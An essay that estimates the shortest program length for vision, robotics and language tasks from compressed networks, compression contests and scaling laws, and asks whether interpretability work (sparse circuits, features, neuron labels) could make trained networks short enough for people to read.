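A trained network, like hand-written code, gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for its task. The file training produces is usually a loose bound, because training needs more weights, at higher precision, than the finished network does. Engineers have spent a decade shrinking networks to run on phones and cheap sensors, and the smaller networks give much tighter bounds.

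### Recognising photographs

In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally compressed AlexNet, the 60-million-weight network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, from 240 megabytes to 6.9 with no loss of accuracy. They first pruned the network, removing the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest, which left about one weight in nine. Then they quantized the remaining weights, rounding them to a small set of shared values so that most needed five to eight bits instead of 32. Finally they gave the most common values the shortest codes, as a file compressor does.

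A better design reduced the size further. SqueezeNet, which Iandola and colleagues published in 2016, had only about 1.2 million weights, and the same three steps compressed it to 0.47 megabytes, or 3.8 million bits. It is as accurate as a single copy of AlexNet. Its first guess is right for 57.5% of the photographs, and all five of its guesses are wrong for about 20%. (The 15.3% error rate that won the contest came from averaging several networks.) The compressed SqueezeNet is about 500 times smaller than the original 240-megabyte AlexNet, so nearly all of those 240 megabytes were unnecessary for the task.

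Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 free parameters. The length of such a network also depends on how many bits each parameter takes. At 32 bits each, 100,000 parameters take up 400 kilobytes, close to the size of SqueezeNet. Lillicrap and Kording stressed that people could not understand even the compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

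Later networks are larger than SqueezeNet but much more accurate. In 2020 Ji Lin and colleagues fitted one into a microcontroller with two megabytes of storage, and its top answer was correct just over 70% of the time. Microsoft's TinyViT-5M, from 2022, has 5.4 million weights and reaches 80.7%. Its training included distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities a much larger network gave for each photograph, rather than only the correct label. Its weights would fit into 5.4 megabytes, or 43 million bits, if each were rounded to eight bits, which usually reduces the accuracy of such networks only slightly.

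All five of TinyViT-5M's guesses are wrong for about 4.4% of ImageNet photographs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 ImageNet photographs, then labelled 1,500 more by hand, with an error rate of 5.1% by the same rule. A model of about five megabytes can therefore match a careful person on this test.

The test is narrower than human vision, though, with 1,000 categories to the roughly 30,000 that people know. Adding categories need not take much space. TinyViT-5M reduces each photograph to 320 numbers before naming it, so each new category adds about 320 weights, and 29,000 more would bring the total to about 15 megabytes. But the network would have to tell apart many more things that look alike, and 320 numbers might be too few. A network's accuracy also depends on the kind of photograph it trained on. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs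 in 2019 by following ImageNet's original procedure, the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A program that could also recognize things in fog, partly covered by blankets or in children's drawings might have to be much longer.

The bounds are looser for robots. Google's RT-1, from 2022, uses 35 million weights to control a mobile robot arm, not counting a separate pretrained network that encodes the instructions. It succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 instructions of the kind it had trained on, such as putting a can in a drawer, and 76% of the time on new ones. RT-1 worked mostly in office kitchens with familiar objects, so it gives no bound on the size of a model that could make tea in an unfamiliar house.

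### Holding a conversation

A very small network can write fluent English if the subject is simple enough. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 with *TinyStories*, a collection of machine-written stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Networks with fewer than ten million weights learned to write several consistent paragraphs in the same style. At four bits a weight, such a network takes up less than five megabytes.

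General conversation takes a far larger model. One of the smallest general models of 2025, Google's Gemma 3 270M, has 270 million weights, or 135 megabytes at four bits each. It followed about half the instructions on a test limited to those a program can check, such as "use at least 300 words". About 170 million of its weights are in the table that gives each word or piece of a word a list of numbers. English alone would need a smaller table, since the vocabulary covers many languages, but this is another case in which words take up more room than the rules for combining them.

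Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, also from 2025, restricts nearly every weight to −1, 0 or 1. Choosing one of three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so its two billion weights fit into 0.4 gigabytes. Microsoft advertised that figure, which excludes the word table of about 0.66 gigabytes at 16 bits a number. BitNet correctly answered 58% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A four-billion-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which takes up about two gigabytes at four bits a weight, scored 81% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose problems are hard for talented teenagers. It writes thousands of words of working before it answers, so its score depends partly on using more running time.

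Small models lag furthest in knowledge of facts. Microsoft's report on Phi-3-mini, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion weights, compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Phi-3-mini was slightly better at grade-school maths, with 82.5% against 78.1%, but answered only 64% of a set of trivia questions, against about 86%. The report attributed this to the model's limited capacity to store facts and suggested connecting it to a search engine. A search engine would help users, but its index would count towards the length of the program. The result supports the argument that independent facts are the main reason a language program is long.

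### Bits in a weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network of a given size can store. They trained small language models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, until the models could store no more. The models held about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the bits in an ordinary weight file hold no learned content.

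Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got a lower figure in 2024, about two bits of knowledge per weight. Their models had to answer questions by recalling facts from invented biographies. Rounding the weights to eight bits did not change the capacity, but rounding them to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

If each weight stores 2 to 3.6 bits, a network of 3.5 to 6 million weights could hold the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for an English speaker's knowledge of the language. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for everything an adult remembers would require 280 to 500 million weights. These figures cover only storage, and a network also needs weights to process what it has stored. Still, they suggest that today's largest models are so long partly because they store much more information than any one person does. A program that only had to converse as well as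 an ordinary adult might be a few hundred megabytes long or less.

### Sixteen megabytes of English

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest asked entrants to predict unseen web text using an artifact of at most 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that the limit covered the weights and the training code, and that training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Programs could access the training data during the test only if it was included in the 16 megabytes, according to the contest's answer to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*. Standard software libraries presumably did not count toward the limit.

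The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text. OpenAI's starting program scored 1.2244. In eight weeks, more than a thousand people, most of them using coding agents, reduced this by 13.6% to 1.058 without increasing the program's length, although any one technique rarely gained more than 1%. Some entries rounded weights more cleverly, and others ran the same layers several times. One kept training on each passage of the test after predicting it. The facts such a program learns from its input don't count towards its length.

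The contest scored models only on prediction, so its winners are not conversational programs. A 16-megabyte model that predicts web text moderately well could still answer questions very badly.

### Compressing an encyclopedia

The Hutter Prize has run since 2006 and is now a contest to find the shortest encoding of enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. The encoding has to reproduce every byte, and its length includes the decompressor. Programs must use less than ten gigabytes of memory and finish within about 50 hours. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. Newer entries such as *cmix-obias* build on their program.

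The program makes up very little of such a total. In the winning entry of 2017, which compressed only the first tenth of the file, the decompressor took up 42,448 bytes and the archive more than 15 million. Such a decompressor starts with almost no built-in knowledge and learns from the text as it unpacks it. The archive therefore contains both structure, meaning facts and regularities when they first appear, and details that no model could have predicted, such as an editor's choice between "large" and "big".

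A 2023 experiment by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much is noise. They compressed enwik9 to about 83 megabytes using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, not counting the model itself. If those 83 megabytes are noise, so is about three quarters of the Hutter record. This estimate is biased downward because Chinchilla was probably trained on much of Wikipedia and memorized some of it, and upward because a better model would predict more of the text. The other quarter of the record, nearly 30 megabytes, is roughly what a compressor has to learn from a gigabyte of Wikipedia.

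*tufazip* (He, 2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes by exceeding the prize's hardware limits. Its decoder includes a small pretrained network whose 34 million weights take up 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit each. The decoder copies the network's two layers to make a twelve-layer network with 163 million weights, which it keeps training on the text it has already unpacked. The compressor trained in exactly the same way, so both make the same predictions and the file doesn't need to include the larger network.

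The decoder starts with a 105-megabyte artifact and rebuilds a network that would fill 326 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. But Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that this takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 chips. As with AlphaZero, the program is shorter if it may spend days preparing than if it must start work at once. Downing adds that a dozen compressors that combine a neural network with other methods do better still.

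### How long they would take to read

A billion weights at four bits each fill 500 megabytes. If every byte were a letter or a space, the file would hold about 83 million words, at six bytes a word. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the file would take about 5,800 hours, or 2.9 working years of 2,000 hours each.

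That is too optimistic, because weights printed as letters are gibberish. Ordinary English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, by Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates. Prose containing everything in the file would therefore run to about four billion characters, which would take a person about 23 working years to read.

| Model | Size in bits | Performance | Read as letters | Read as prose |
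|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 3.8 million | 57.5% of ImageNet photographs right at the first guess | 5.5 hours | 44 hours |
| TinyViT-5M, 8 bits a weight | 43 million | 80.7% of the same | 63 hours | 500 hours |
| Parameter Golf winner | up to 128 million | 1.058 bits per byte of web text | 190 hours | 1,500 hours |
| RT-1, 8 bits a weight | 280 million | 97% of familiar instructions | 410 hours | 3,300 hours |
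| Gemma 3 270M, 4 bits a weight | 1.1 billion | About half of checkable instructions | 1,600 hours | 6.3 working years |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights at 4 bits | 16 billion | 81% of competition maths problems | 12 working years | 93 working years |

The developers measured the scores of the uncompressed models in the lower rows using more precise weights than the sizes shown allow. At those sizes, the scores would probably be somewhat lower, especially at four bits per weight.

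A person could read a prose version of TinyViT-5M in about three months, so length alone would not prevent someone from reading a whole program that sorts web photographs into 1,000 categories at a careful person's error rate. But nobody knows how to write that prose, and looking at each weight for one second would take 1,500 hours and teach the reader almost nothing.

Language models use far more information than a speaker apparently needs. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a speaker needs 12.5 million bits, which would take 18 hours to read as letters and about 150 hours as prose. Gemma would take years to read, and it is not good at conversation. The estimate leaves out most knowledge of the world, which must account for some of the gap. Wasteful storage may account for some of the rest.

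### Length and error

The size of a language model depends heavily on how accurate it has to be. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their errors. With unlimited training data, the formula becomes

loss = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of weights. E is the part of the text's unpredictability that no model can remove, which is noise. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model grows. They estimated α as 0.34, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many weights. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reanalysed the data, found mistakes in the original fit, and put α at about 0.35. The factor is then 7.3.

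With Epoch's constants, a model of one billion weights has a reducible loss of 0.36 per token (a word or piece of a word), on top of 1.82 that no model can avoid. Halving the reducible loss three times would take about 400 billion weights. If each weight takes four bits and each byte is written as one letter, reading the smaller model would take three working years, and reading the larger one would take more than a thousand.

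A long tail of facts would produce this kind of curve. If the nth most common fact comes up in proportion to 1/n^1.35, a program that stores the N most common facts misses a share of cases that falls roughly as 1/N^0.35, which is the measured pattern. This tail would lie between the two earlier examples, in which frequencies fell as 1/n and 1/n^2. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2023. But similar curves also follow from other theories, based on the difficulty of approximating smooth functions, so the measured exponent is only weak evidence that the facts are independent.

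The formula also describes models trained in one particular way, not the shortest possible programs. L(e, t) can't be larger than the size of the best models at each level of error, but it could be much smaller.

In vision, greater accuracy has in some respects taken less extra length. TinyViT-5M's file is 11 times as long as SqueezeNet's, and its first guess is wrong on 19.3% of images, compared with 42.5% for SqueezeNet, though part of this gain came from six years of better training methods. The 21-million-weight TinyViT is about four times as long as TinyViT-5M and still gets 15.2% wrong. Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in ImageNet, and a longer program can remove those errors only by memorising the labels.

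### How fast the bounds are falling

In their work on the *Densing Law*, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues compared open language models released since 2023. They estimated that the number of weights needed for a given score on standard tests halves about every three and a half months, which would make models with the same score about 11 times smaller each year. If this continued, a 500-megabyte model could be matched by one of 1.5 megabytes, the size of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, in about two and a half years.

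The trend is unlikely to continue that far. A network holds at most 3.6 bits per weight, so if it shrinks elevenfold every year, it must eventually lose some facts. Developers also tune small models to do well on the standard tests, which exaggerates the trend. The bound may keep falling quickly for skills such as school mathematics, but much more slowly for factual knowledge, such as facts about songs and staplers.

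Most other work measures the computing needed to train a model, which is easily confused with the model's size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of better data and better models by training small models with each year's published methods on each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

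If these gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold. A developer who cut the weights and the training data by the same factor could then make the model nearly seven times smaller over the six years, a far smaller reduction than the *Densing Law* implies for a single year. This is partly because developers now train small models for much longer than they would if they cared only about training costs, and often use larger models to teach them. Patel and Han's finding also bears on whether anyone can find a short program, because if most of the improvement came from better data, the main obstacle to good small models may have been choosing what to teach them.

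The Hutter Prize total fell by only 5% between July 2019 and September 2024. If three quarters of the total is noise, even a large improvement in the model reduces it only slightly.

### Why lower loss need not mean a shorter program

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training as building a compressor and proposes loss as a common measure of progress. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

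The test text was code from OpenAI's own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

These numbers show that the models compress better in one sense, because they leave fewer bits in the second part of the two-part description. The chart omits the first part, the length of the model itself. The loss could have fallen because OpenAI built larger models, which would tell us nothing new about the shortest program at a given error. It could also have fallen because models with the same number of weights now reach a lower loss, as in Parameter Golf, which would lower the bound on that program's length. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the 2026 drop fits a mixture of the two,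 with two years of delayed research arriving at once, followed by several larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted the same results plotted against training computation. To study the artifact's length, we would want them plotted against compressed size.

A larger model's extra weights can easily take up more bits than they save. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* gives the example of a model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits, or 0.00125 bytes, on every byte of text. The larger model gives a shorter total description only after 800 terabytes of text. The fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.99 to 0.76 saves about a third of a bit per token. If it had required an extra terabyte of weights, the total description would become shorter only after 24 trillion tokens. Delétang and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, in which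 Chinchilla saved over 900 megabytes on enwik9 with weights that took up about 140 gigabytes.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them.

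Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured this effect in 19 open models with eight billion to a trillion weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a combined index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models. Later training can change a model's behaviour with very few extra bits, as the experiments with 13 coefficients showed, so some of this gain may have added almost nothing to the length of the program. But all the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of the gain may have come from more running time.

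## Whether structure inside trained networks shortens their description

A weight file lists a network's weights but not which of them work together. If training tends to produce separate parts with narrow interfaces, researchers may be able to describe those parts in much less space than the weights take up. Even if they can't, they may be able to find the few parts that matter for a particular question, as a programmer does in a well-organised program.

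Training seems to create some modularity. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks typically divided into such groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights. But a network could meet this low standard and still have so many connections between groups that nobody could understand one group alone.

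### Circuits in networks of mostly zeros

In an ordinary network nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. To limit these interactions, they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

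They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it is nearly a module with a narrow interface.

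Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the code so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and they used such lists to make the model err. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that nobody had seen is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. But six of the circuit's channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components they left out of their account had another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

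Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Sparsity makes a network easier to interpret without necessarily making its description shorter. An ordinary weight file lists the weights in a fixed order, so their positions take up no space. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each nonzero weight's position takes about 11.4 bits, in addition to the bits for its value. For ten million nonzero weights, the positions alone take up 14 megabytes. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to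 interpret. That change lengthens the description, because each nonzero weight has more possible positions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the surviving weights one at a time and finds that a substantial fraction can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. But at ten seconds a sentence, a person would need nearly 14 working years to read one sentence about each of ten million weights. A weight may also need more than one sentence, since it can do different things in different circuits.

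### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Another approach takes an ordinary network and tries to separate its weights into mechanisms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full list of weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is as long as the original list but should be simple enough to specify with far fewer numbers. They define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour, averaged over the training examples. Roughly, the description length for one example is

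Σ over the components used (log₂ C + length of the component)

The first term is the number of bits needed to name a component. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally long components and uses 20 of them on a given input. Naming those 20 takes about 200 bits, and the reader then has to study 2% of the components. The objective therefore measures how much someone must read to explain one input. All 1,000 components must still add up to the original weights, so the full set can't be shorter than the shortest description of those weights.

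Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered them even when five features were packed into two numbers or a computation was spread over two layers. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and a more robust version by three members of the team, also from 2025, handled only slightly larger toy models. Later that year Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. They located components for a few concepts, such as golf and basketball, which is still much easier than accounting for all the model's weights.

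### Millions of features

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of features, to much larger models. In 2023 Anthropic turned the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 it trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on any one token, and about two thirds were never active. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 the same year.

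Both left a lot unexplained. Anthropic's features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity they described, leaving up to 35% unaccounted for. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activity through its autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

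The missing features were mostly for rare things. Anthropic's researchers estimated that isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active features. We would expect this if a language model stores many separate facts, most of them rare, and it suggests that a complete list of features would be extremely long.

A list of features also doesn't explain how the features work together. Anthropic (2025) studies this in a second step, by tracing how features affect one another as the model responds to a prompt. According to Gao and colleagues, the connections are too noisy to give a clean circuit unless researchers trace them separately for each prompt. They add that an earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

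Labels that sound sensible are weak evidence of real structure. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. A label is more convincing if it predicts what the network will do, as in the example of the overlong list of brackets.

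### Neurons with one job

Researchers turned to features largely because individual neurons looked unreadable. One well-known neuron in a vision network responded to both cats' faces and car fronts, and researchers on a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence.

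Cammarata roughly estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity. Jobs that seem unrelated often turn out to be extensions of one another. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included.

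Cammarata also trained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had many neurons for different kinds of car. So a larger network's parts can be just as clear, but there are more of them to describe.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so the neuron looks much more confusing than it is.

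Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A person could therefore recognise the parts involved in a fact, but couldn't check or correct the fact in one place, as they could in a program built on Parnas's principle.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions predict neurons' behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The model was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could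 have repaired.

Tigges and colleagues also report that the model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relies on few neurons at a time. It sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those blocks raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That increase is larger than it sounds, because most of a language model's loss comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. By Epoch AI's version of the scaling formula, replacing an ordinary model of 35 billion weights with one of about 10 billion would raise the loss by a similar amount.

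inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active block untouched, and counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

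### A sentence for every part

These counts give a rough idea of how long it would take to read a labelled network. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles in total. The reading times in the table assume one sentence per part and ten seconds per sentence.

| What the sentences describe | Sentences | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on one token, Claude 3 Sonnet | 300 | 50 minutes |
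| Neurons needed for one token, smallest Gemma 3 | 14,000 | 39 hours |
| Neurons needed for one token, largest Gemma 3 | 286,000 | 790 hours |
| All neuron poles, Qwen3-32B | 3.3 million | 4.6 working years |
| All features that are ever active, Claude 3 Sonnet | 12 million | 17 working years |

The labels for Qwen3-32B, which a team could read in a few months, contain far less information than the network. A 15-word label has about 90 characters and carries about one bit per character, so 3.3 million labels carry about 300 million bits. Even at four bits each, the weights take up about 130 billion bits. Some of those bits are wasted, and a reader who knows what the *Titanic* was can get a lot from a label like "stories about the *Titanic*", but it is hard to believe that the weights are over 400 times longer than they need to be.

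Much of what the labels leave out is how strongly neurons act and how they interact. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, which determine how strongly it responds to each signal and what it adds to the output. If one neuron is labelled "responds to handles" and another "responds to saucers", a reader still can't tell whether the model will call a particular object a cup or a mug, because that depends on how strongly each neuron pushes the output towards each word. The labels also don't describe the model's six billion attention weights, which control how information moves from one part of the text to another.

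Describing the interactions between neurons could take far longer than describing the neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers. If each neuron mattered to only twenty others, as in Simon's nearly empty world, there would be 33 million interactions, and reading a sentence about each would take 46 working years. If one pair in a thousand mattered, it would take more than 1,800 working years. The case for readability therefore depends more on how many interactions matter than on how many neurons have a single function.

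### A change of priorities

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account had proved difficult. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad behaviour and finding its causes.

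This is only weak evidence that a complete account is impossible, because Lindsey also gives urgent practical reasons for the change. Partial accounts are already useful. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and help an auditor find hidden behaviours (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained to detect harmful text, but steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

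### Explanatory optimism

Researchers who try to explain a network assume that people could understand its parts once they were found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either form, and they leave defining the class of intelligences to later work.

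The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on so-called alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. If it is false, good organisation won't be enough to make these networks comprehensible. The networks could also be too long to read in practice, even if the principle is true. A network that contained only plain facts about staplers and balloons would satisfy even the strong principle, yet a person might need a thousand years to read it.

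Chess programs that play better than any person may be a harder case than language models, which learn from text that people wrote. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were rare in human play and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. This supports the principle, but the researchers had first discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, which may have removed the most alien ones.

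Failing to understand part of a network wouldn't refute the principle, because a better explanation might exist. Cammarata's team can't yet explain 2–4% of poles, but might be able to with better tools. A more informative test would be to give people longer and longer descriptions of a network and measure how well they predict its behaviour on new inputs. If their predictions kept improving, the network would be understandable, though its description would be long. If their predictions stopped improving while they were still far from the network's actual behaviour, even when the descriptions covered every part that experiments had shown to matter, that would count against the principle. The evidence would be stronger if this happened with several kinds of description and with readers who had years of practice.

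The 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues is a first step toward this kind of measurement, but a model made the predictions, and the figure covers only strong activity in one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron with a simulation based on its description would be a much harder test, because errors in each layer would carry over into the next.
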